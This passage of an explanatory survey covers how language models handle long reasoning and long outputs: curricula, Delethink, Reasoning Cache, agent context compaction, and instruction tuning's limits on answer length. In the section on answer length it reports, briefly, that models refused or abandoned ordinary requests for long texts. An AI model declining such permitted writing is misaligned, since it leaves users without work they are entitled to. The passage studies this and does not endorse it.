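Real problems also contain steps that depend on each other. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked school-level word problems into chains, so that each answer supplied a number for the next question. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 83% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of two-step chains and 57% of three-step chains, but it solved 35% and 20%. Longer reasoning evidently takes more than the ability to solve each step on its own, and may also require keeping track of intermediate results.

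### Raising the budget gradually

Training on hard problems with a larger token budget gives the model almost no reward to learn from. Motwani and colleagues' model solved 3.6% of five-step chains before training. At that rate, if the model wrote eight answers to each problem, it would get all eight wrong on three quarters of the problems. Training only on five-step chains brought no improvement. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that when only correct final answers earned a reward, about 0.2% of the model's attempts were usable for training, compared with about 95% under the method it proposes.

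A curriculum, which moves from easy to harder material, gives the model more successes to learn from. Motwani and colleagues trained on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Each stage also prepared the model for the next. After training on chains of up to three steps, the model solved 15.6% of four-step chains, up from 6.7%. Accuracy on five-step chains rose to 9.8%. Both relative gains are large, but the model still failed on about 90% of the longest chains.

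Setlur and colleagues raise the thinking budget together with the difficulty. At each stage, they choose the smallest budget at which the model finishes most of its answers and would still benefit from more thinking. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained with budgets of up to 16K tokens, kept improving with budgets of up to 32K. Wu and colleagues report that performance under such curricula usually stops improving beyond three to four times the training budget.

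Training with long thinking budgets also takes a lot of compute. Developers usually fix the total number of tokens in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning they fix the number of problems, so longer chains of thought increase both the sequence length and the total number of tokens. Thinking *S* times longer therefore takes about *S*² times as much attention computation, or 16 times as much for 96K tokens as for 24K.

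Generation also slows down as answers get longer. A GPU stores the keys and values of every answer it is generating, so it can generate fewer long answers at once. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, calculate that generation speed is roughly inversely proportional to length, so generation time also grows with *S*². From the timing of individual training steps, they estimate that training a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to think for about 95,000 tokens on average would take the equivalent of one H100 GPU running for 27 months.

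### Delethink

Aghajohari and colleagues' method, Delethink, keeps the sequence short by deleting most of the earlier reasoning at regular intervals. It would take 7 H100-months for the same amount of thinking.

The model reads the problem and writes up to 8K tokens. If it hasn't finished, the software starts a new sequence with the problem, the first hundred tokens of reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the last 4K tokens, and deletes the rest. The model then writes up to 4K more tokens, and the process repeats. Five chunks allow up to 8K + 4 × 4K = 24K thinking tokens. The reward depends only on the final answer and applies to every chunk. The model isn't told to write a summary, but it does better if the last 4K tokens of a chunk contain whatever it needs to continue.

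On math contests, the 1.5-billion-parameter Delethink model matched or outperformed the same model trained in the ordinary way with 24K tokens. The gap was larger beyond the training budget. The ordinary model's accuracy leveled off at about 24K tokens, while the Delethink model's kept rising up to 128K. The Delethink model took as many as 140,000 tokens to solve some problems.

Aghajohari and colleagues then continued training with 23 chunks, which allow 96K thinking tokens. After 150 more steps, the model solved 49% of the AIME 2024 problems, with solutions averaging 36K tokens. That score may be somewhat inflated because they had used AIME 2024 to choose between saved versions of their models. Training an ordinary model at 96K for comparison was too expensive for them.

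Another test supports the idea that models learn to stop near their budget. Aghajohari and colleagues took the model trained in the ordinary way at 24K and applied Delethink only at inference. Accuracy rose by nearly 4%, almost as much as it had from reinforcement learning. The gain disappeared with chunks of 16K instead of 8K. They suggest that the model, seeing less than 8K tokens of its own reasoning, behaves as if it had plenty of budget left. With chunks of 2K, however, several models almost never finished.

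### Why the saving is fourfold

Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that splitting a long sequence into chunks cuts GPU time about fourfold, from 27 months to 7. Attention work alone suggests a larger saving, since one sequence of 96K tokens takes 96² = 9,216 units and 23 chunks of 8K take 23 × 8² = 1,472, about a sixth as much.

The model processes each carried-over token twice, once when writing it and again at the start of the next chunk. The chunks contain 184K tokens in total instead of 96K, so the work outside attention nearly doubles. For reasoning shorter than about 30K tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues calculate that Delethink needs slightly more operations than ordinary reasoning. That break-even point implies that, for this model, attention takes as much work as everything else combined in a sequence of about 22K tokens. The third row of the table uses this figure.

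| | One sequence of 96K | 23 chunks of 8K | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention work (units) | 9,216 | 1,472 | 6.3-fold |
| Other work (units) | 2,112 | 4,048 | none; it nearly doubles |
| All operations (units) | 11,328 | 5,520 | 2.1-fold |
| GPU time (H100-months) | 27 | 7 | 3.9-fold |

Total operations fall only by half, but GPU time falls further because it also depends on memory. At 24K tokens, generating the answers took 170 seconds per training step with the ordinary method and 130 seconds with Delethink, whose chunks leave room to generate more answers at once. The backward pass, which depends mainly on operations, took 70 seconds with the ordinary method and 80 seconds with Delethink.

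These timings roughly match the fourfold saving. Going from 24K to 96K should multiply generation time by 16 for ordinary reasoning and by 4 for Delethink. If the time for the backward pass grows with total operations, a step would take about 3,400 seconds with ordinary reasoning and 890 with Delethink. This check is rough because the predicted slowdown in generation is idealized, but it suggests that the memory saving matters about as much as the attention saving.

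### Reasoning Cache

Wu and colleagues replace the deleted text with a summary. The model writes a solution of up to 16K tokens and summarizes it in one or two paragraphs, and the software discards everything else. Next the model reads the problem and the summary and writes a new solution, which may check the old one, refine it or try another approach. It combines the old summary and the new solution into an updated summary, and the cycle repeats. Thirty-two turns allow 512K tokens of thinking, but no turn is longer than the model's usual reasoning.

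The method relies on models being better at improving on a summarized attempt than at solving the problem from scratch. Wu and colleagues strengthened this skill in Qwen3-4B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. The model wrote new solutions from its own summaries and got a reward for each correct one. They reused saved summaries as starting points, so the model trained on later and later turns without generating a very long run each time.

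On the November 2025 problems of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), accuracy rose from 40% to nearly 70% with 512K tokens. The table compares several versions at smaller budgets, and its last two columns give scores on olympiad-level mathematics and science questions. The versions with the loop had 192K tokens for AIME and HMMT and 256K for the other tests.

| Model with 4 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
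|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16K tokens | 46.0 | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 32K | 54.8 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 21.5 |
| Specialized reasoning model, 81K | 81.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 25.7 |
| Base model with the loop | 59.4 | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, then the loop | 66.0 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| Trained for the loop | 74.9 | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |

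Much of the gain comes from the loop itself. On HMMT, the loop raised the base model's score by 17 points before any training for it, and training added about 10 more. HMMT has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little, even though each model tried every problem 16 times. The specialized model still did better on AIME. Training for the loop used only mathematics problems, so the improvement in science suggests that the model learned a general way of using its earlier work.

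The summaries need enough detail, since accuracy fell when Wu and colleagues limited them to the answer alone. Accuracy was also lower when the model reread its full previous solution. Shortening each turn from 16K to 8K tokens made little difference, but at 4K about half the solutions were unfinished and accuracy fell a lot.

### Do these methods generalize to longer sequences?

For sequence length, Delethink and Reasoning Cache avoid the generalization problem instead of solving it. The model never reads a sequence much longer than those it trained on, and the methods do not help it find a fact in a 500-page document. Aghajohari and colleagues say that their approach could never work for retrieval from long texts.

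But length can also mean the number of reasoning steps, as Kazemnejad and colleagues define it. By that definition, a model trained on 16K tokens of reasoning that improves up to 512K does generalize. The number of steps grows, but the amount of information the model needs at any moment may stay the same.

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* proves that a Transformer that writes summaries can carry out any computation with sequences whose length grows with the memory the computation needs. Without summaries, the length grows with the number of steps. In the paper's Sudoku experiments, small models learned to imitate a search procedure that fills in a digit, follows the consequences and backtracks after a contradiction. The models with summaries recorded the state of the search after every 512 tokens. After training only on puzzles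 that took up to 4,096 tokens, a somewhat larger model of this kind solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between 1 million and 9 million tokens. Models without summaries failed on puzzles that needed much more than their training length.

This is extrapolation by a factor of hundreds, but Sudoku is an ideal case because a summary of the search stays short however long the search has run, and the training data included examples of exactly what to record. In most problems, nobody can specify in advance which information will be needed later.

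A crossword is harder to summarize, because the solver has to remember every word found so far. Aghajohari and colleagues applied Delethink to two large reasoning models without further training. The models did about as well as with their full reasoning on 7-by-7 grids, but worse on 14-by-14 grids. One of them, Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, also solved more contest problems when it could keep more of its earlier text. Wu and colleagues expect their method to do poorly on problems with many possibilities to try, because the model may repeat failed attempts that its summary leaves out.

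The model may also keep the wrong details in its summaries. Wu and colleagues tried rewarding each summary according to how often the solutions based on it were correct, but this made the trained model worse. Their explanation is that a good summary of a very hard problem still earns nothing if the next attempt fails.

### Compaction in agents

AI agents have made the same problem common. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a coding model that used an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per software problem. That is about 52,000 tokens per turn, so the total probably counts the history again each time the model reads it. Even so, long tasks can fill a context window several times over.

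Developers deal with this by compaction, which means summarizing earlier history, and have begun to include it in training. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the company's first model trained to use compaction to work across several context windows, over millions of tokens in a single task. By 2026 compaction had become routine. *Slipstream* (2026) notes that agent systems often trigger it well before the window is full, because accuracy declines as the context grows.

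The quality of the summary affects how many tasks a model solves. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-4.7-Flash on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to real software, using summaries written by different models. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 49.0% of the tasks with the worst summarizer and 55.5% with the best, a difference of 13 tasks. The average run involved only about one summary, so the effect could be larger in runs with many.

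Li and colleagues then trained a model to code and summarize together. The model works within a budget of 64K or 80K tokens. When fewer than about 10,000 remain, it writes a summary and continues with the summary and the last two turns. With up to three of these compactions, a run can be four times as long as the budget. The final result of the task determines the reward for everything, including the summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, training raised GLM-4.7-Flash by 5.5 points to 56.0% and the larger GLM-4.5-Air by 6.6 points to 66.4%, compared with the same models using compaction without this training. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, included the method in its training.

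Rewarding summaries thus seems to have worked better for coding agents than for Wu and colleagues' mathematics model, though the two projects used different rewards and training methods. In both cases, the final reward is a weak signal of any single summary's quality because, as *RECAP* (2026) points out, the success of a long task also depends on many later actions and perhaps further summaries.

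Compaction is also hard to time. Waiting until the context window is full leaves outdated material in it for many turns, while compacting at fixed intervals may interrupt a half-finished step. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains coding agents to decide when a stage of the work is complete and ready to summarize.

A summary can also mislead an agent without losing any facts. Most of the 29 compaction prompts surveyed in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) include instructions to record decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent can't tell its own earlier plans from what it learned from the environment, so it may treat a guess as a fact. The paper proposes comparing each summary entry with the original history and removing entries that contain only plans or interpretations.

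Repeatedly compacting an agent's history into a summary can make the agent slow to react to new information. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared the actions an agent chose after reading its full history with those it chose after reading a summary updated several times. Recent events that should have changed the agent's course had less influence when it worked from the summary. The experiments don't fully separate the possible causes, which include missing information, a distorted account of progress, and failure to use what the summary contains.

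## How does instruction tuning limit the lengths a model can handle?

Instruction tuning mainly limits how much a model writes, and has much less effect on how much it can read if pretraining covered long text. The answers in tuning examples average a few hundred tokens, and in a 2024 experiment, a model's longest answers were about as long as the longest ones in its tuning data. Adding long examples to the tuning data removes much of this limit. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both average about 9,000 words when users ask for 8,000 to 10,000.

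### Why tuning examples are short

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives averages for its tuning data in a table that leaves out two smaller categories. Each example consists of a conversation and the final response that the model learns to write.

| Type of example | Share of examples | Turns | Tokens in total | Tokens in final response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.7% | 6.3 | 974 | 317 |
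| Reasoning and tools | 21.2% | 3.1 | 662 | 302 |
| Code | 14.9% | 2.7 | 753 | 375 |
| Long context | 0.11% | 6.7 | 38,136 | 741 |
| All examples | 100% | 4.7 | 846 | 310 |

Long-context examples make up about 5% of the tokens, because each is 45 times as long as the average example. Nearly all of that length is in the prompt, and the final responses average about 550 words, so even these examples give the model little training in writing long responses.

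Examples in other instruction-tuning data sets are also short. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) report that conversations in UltraChat, a widely used public data set, average 1,200 tokens and reach 4,100 at most. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined 180,000 chat examples used to tune GLM-4 and found that 72% of the answers had at most 500 words, 98% had at most 1,000, and only about 180 answers had more than 2,000.

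Instruction tuning limits length partly because long examples take people a long time to write and check. Meta found it largely impractical to have people read long documents and write examples about them, so it used earlier versions of Llama 3 to generate most of the long examples. The model wrote a question and answer about an 8,000-token chunk of a document, and the training example used the whole document as the prompt. This lengthens the prompt but not the answer. Meta's annotators also compared two answers at each turn of a conversation, and the answers averaged 284 tokens. Comparing two 10,000-word answers would mean reading 20,000 words for a single judgment.

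Much of the instruction-tuning data comes from models that answer briefly themselves. For each prompt, Meta sampled 10 to 30 answers from its best current model and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. It also capped answer length so that the answers would fit in GPU memory. If the current model writes briefly, the next model learns from brief answers. Bai and colleagues point out that data generated by existing models therefore can't raise the limit on answer length.

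Some newer tuning data has longer examples. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes tuning examples that are mostly 8K to 64K tokens long, with only 21 mathematics examples in the 128K and 256K groups. The developers used this data in a context-extension stage with 1M-token sequences, so a typical sequence must have contained many separate examples.

### Answers end where the examples ended

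Bai and colleagues asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the Roman Empire. No model wrote much more than 2,000 words. Average length fell for requests above 10,000 words because the models refused more often.

To find the cause, they tuned GLM-4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that accepts 128,000 tokens, on three versions of the 180,000 examples. The versions differed only in maximum answer length.

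| Longest answer in the tuning data | Examples kept | Longest answers the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two versions differ in only about 2% of the examples, yet the longest answers doubled in length. GLM-4-9B had processed much longer sequences in pretraining, so unfamiliar positions can't explain the limit. The test used one base model and eight writing tasks, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

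The typical length of a model's answers follows its tuning examples less closely than the maximum length does. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 on two sets of 1,000 examples. The answers in one set were more than twice as long as those in the other, but the two tuned models wrote answers of similar length. Their test questions didn't ask for a particular length, whereas Bai and colleagues measured how long a model's answers could get when it was asked for long ones. A model's longest answers may therefore depend on the longest examples even if its usual answers don't.

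### The token that ends an answer

A tuning example normally ends with an end-of-sequence token, and the software stops generating when the model produces it. At every step, the model assigns some probability to this token. If every long answer in the tuning data ended before 2,000 words, the model has been trained on many examples of stopping near that point and none of continuing past it. Reinforcement learning with a fixed thinking budget can have a similar effect, as the previous section described.

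Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, separated the decision to stop from the ability to write the right content. One of their tasks was the benchmark mentioned earlier, in which models turn commands into lists of actions. They trained small Transformers on outputs up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones, up to 48 actions. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers under three conditions.

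| Longest output in training | Model decides when to stop | Same model, forced to continue to the correct length | Trained without an end token, stopped at the correct length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0 | 53 | 58 |
| 30 actions | 9 | 78 | 89 |
| 40 actions | 0 | 97 | 100 |

Most failures came from stopping at the wrong place. A model that got nothing right on its own got 97% right when the software prevented it from stopping early. Training without the end token brought a smaller additional gain. Newman and colleagues explain this gain with experiments on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. To predict where a sequence ends, these networks tracked their position in it, and their internal states became disorganized beyond the training length. In a bracket-matching test with sequences ten times as long as those in training, LSTMs trained without the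 end token scored up to 98%, compared with 60% to 68% for those trained with it.

The same distinction held for German-to-English translation, but the benefit of training without the end token almost disappeared. Transformers trained on sentences of up to 25 tokens scored 13.3 out of 100 on longer sentences. The score rose to 17.1 when the software chose the stopping point, and only to 17.4 when the models were also trained without the end token. Newman and colleagues suggest that ordinary language contains other clues to length, so removing the token changes less. All these models were small and trained from scratch, so the experiments support the mechanism but don't measure its effect in a large pretrained model.

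*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a model whose developers had left the end token out of the training loss, so the model got no practice predicting that token. It sometimes gave a short answer and then continued with unrelated text that looked like a web page. Meta had a different problem with the token in preference training, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Both answers end with the same token, so training pushes its probability up and down at once. Some models then repeated themselves at the end or stopped abruptly, so Meta removed the token from the preference-training loss.

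Changing how a model generates text can also make its answers longer without further training. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) lowered the probability of tokens associated with known failures, such as ending early or skipping sections. This increased the average length of one model's output by 148% and reduced the variation between runs by 69%. The model could evidently write more than it usually did.

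To reach a requested length, a model has to track how much it has written, so the end token doesn't explain every short answer. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models to write texts of given lengths and report the word counts. When asked for long texts, models typically wrote too little and overestimated the count. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number. When the request was for 8,192 words, more than 10% of responses on average avoided the task, for example by refusing it or stopping partway. Zhang and colleagues also found refusals in a base model, which has no instruction tuning, so tuning isn't the only source of this behavior.

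### Adding long examples

To fix this, Bai and colleagues added long answers to the tuning data. Since no model would write such answers in a single response, they had GPT-4o plan a text paragraph by paragraph, with a word count for each, and then write the paragraphs in order with all the earlier ones in its input. This produced texts of up to about 20,000 words. They collected 6,000 examples with answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words and mixed them with the 180,000 ordinary ones.

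The tuned models could write 10,000 to 20,000 words. Bai and colleagues scored length from 0 to 100, with 0 for texts less than a third or more than four times the requested length. On requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words, GLM-4-9B scored 0 without the new training examples and 80 with them. It probably couldn't write longer texts because fewer than 100 of the examples had 20,000 words or more.

The weighting of training examples also matters. If every example has equal weight, a token in a 10,000-token answer counts about one thirty-third as much as a token in a 300-token answer. Models trained with this weighting did worse on long tasks, so Bai and colleagues gave every token equal weight instead.

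However, long examples alone were not enough. Bai and colleagues also tried tuning on 6,000 long texts from pretraining data, paired with instructions that a model had written for them. The tuned model still scored 0 on the longest requests, which they attribute to messy web text and to instructions that didn't resemble real requests.

A much smaller set of well-chosen examples worked almost as well as the full set. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, found that 71% of the 6,000 prompts didn't specify a length. Some of the others had answers far from the requested length, such as 16,199 words for a request of 50,000. They kept only the 666 examples whose answers came close to a stated length. With less than 4% as many training examples as the original method, they tuned the chat version of GLM-4-9B to a length score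 of 77.4, compared with the original method's 78.6. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model to write long texts from nothing. More likely, pretraining had provided most of the ability, and tuning changed when the model used it.

The method also has drawbacks. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) describes the synthetic long answers as often incoherent and monotonous, and instead uses reinforcement learning with rewards for length, quality and structure. Output length can become erratic too. When He and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model tuned with Bai and colleagues' method the same request five times, the standard deviation of the output length exceeded its average at one requested length.

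### How far newer models still fall short

In 2025, most models still did poorly on long requests. When a request specifies an exact length, Zhang and colleagues score a text 40 if it is 18% too short and 8 if it is half the requested length. On requests for 4,096 words or more, none of the 26 models consistently scored above 40. When asked for at least 32,768 words, or for as many as their output limits allowed, only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the target even in the longest tenth of their answers. A developer's stated maximum output is therefore weak evidence of how much a model will write.

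The gap between models has since become large. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words.

| Model | Average words written |
|---|---|
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 |
| GPT-5 | 9,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 |

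GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the requested length on average, while LongWriter-Zero wrote too much. Reaching the length doesn't guarantee a good story, because contradictions in the plot, characters or setting accumulated roughly in proportion to length. GPT-5 produced 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.71 for GPT-4o.

Models still give mixed results when asked for much longer texts. In He and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini wrote an average of 959 words, about 5% of the target, when asked for a text of 100 sections. Newer models do much better if they can write in parts. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) describes a project that prompted GPT models part by part to write very long texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's essays averaged 36,000 characters and GPT-5's averaged 313,000, or about 78,000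 tokens. The target for stories was 200,000 tokens.

By late 2026, the problem was often excess length. When *MA-Bench* (2026) tested models on writing operational plans, GPT-6 Astra wrote about 7,100 words without a limit and 2,300 with a limit of 3,000. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote about 5,200 words under the same limit and exceeded it in all 30 plans. Models can also treat a limit as a target. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026), all eight models answering questions on contested topics wrote more with a limit of 1,000 words than with no length instruction. These results leave open how far the newest models can go, because upper limits don't test whether a model can fill a request for 50,000 words in one answer.

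### Long inputs after short tuning

The evidence conflicts on whether training with only short examples harms a model's handling of long inputs. Meta extended Llama 3 from 8K to 128K tokens at the end of pretraining, then found that tuning with only short examples significantly reduced its long-context abilities. Meta got the best balance between short and long tasks when 0.1% of the tuning data was synthetic long-context examples. In the later preference training, using only short examples did not harm long-context abilities. Meta suspects this was because preference training took fewer steps than tuning.

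Gao and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They trained Llama 3 8B on another 40 billion tokens, half of them in a stage with sequences of up to 512K tokens, and then tuned it on a billion tokens of UltraChat. They compared this with tuning on mixtures that included synthetic questions, retrieval tasks and summaries based on long documents. The table gives some of the scores.

| Long synthetic share of tuning tokens | Average of six tasks | Questions on books, 512K | Looking up values, 512K |
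|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| 1% | 54.1 | 45.3 | 61.5 |
| 10% | 53.9 | 41.7 | 70.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 42.3 | 45.8 |

A 50% share of long examples clearly does harm, but the differences between 0% and 10% are small and inconsistent. The evidence that this model didn't need long examples is stronger than the evidence that even 1% does damage. The final model also benefited from longer inputs. Its score on questions about books rose from 31.7 with the first 32K tokens of each book to 49.7 with 512K. But its last pretraining stage also used a length of 512K, so the test doesn't show extrapolation beyond the training length, and it didn't measure performance on long answers.

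Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with earlier work. The first is that other models may have had too little long-context pretraining, so long tuning examples made up for it. This doesn't fit Llama 3.1 well, because Gao and colleagues count 800 billion tokens in Meta's long-context pretraining, 20 times as many as in their own, though at shorter lengths. The second is that Meta used far more short tuning data, which gave the model more opportunity to lose its long-context abilities. Meta's finding that preference training did no harm when it ran for fewer steps supports the second explanation.

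Later work mostly agrees that a moderate amount of tuning on short examples is safe. *From 128K to 4M* (2025) reports strong results for models with context windows of 128K to 4M tokens after tuning on 100,000 examples, all shorter than 8K tokens. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) reports that tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on two public instruction collections produced a model almost as good as Meta's own tuned version. Neither result shows what happens with a tuning set as large as Meta's.

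Long examples may still be worth including for other reasons. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) reports that tuning Gao and colleagues' pretrained model on long inputs generally improved its results on short tasks. In *Writing-RL* (2025), reinforcement learning on long writing tasks also improved reasoning over long inputs in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### Conversations longer than the examples

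A conversation can be longer than those in the tuning data while staying well within the pretraining length. In Meta's general English examples, a turn averages about 155 tokens, so a 100-turn conversation would have about 15,500 tokens. That would fill only 12% of Llama 3.1's context window, but the conversation would have 16 times as many turns as the average example. The model has processed many texts of that length, but it has had little training in acting as an assistant so far into a conversation. Reasoning models face a similar problem when their reasoning continues past the length limit used in training.

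Developers can train a model directly to stay consistent over a conversation. Meta had annotators write standing instructions, such as planning meals for a particular family, and then judge whether the model still followed them as the conversation went on. But Meta's preference data, which included these conversations and other tasks, averaged only 3.8 turns per conversation.

Some evidence suggests that models follow instructions less well after a long input. Zhang and colleagues asked 26 models to continue a text at a given length, supplying from under 1,000 to over 5,000 words of it. For 21 of them, accuracy at following the length instruction dropped markedly as the input grew. These were single requests with a long document, so the result may not carry over to conversations. A conversation also contains the model's own earlier answers, which may help it keep following its instructions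 or reinforce a departure from them.
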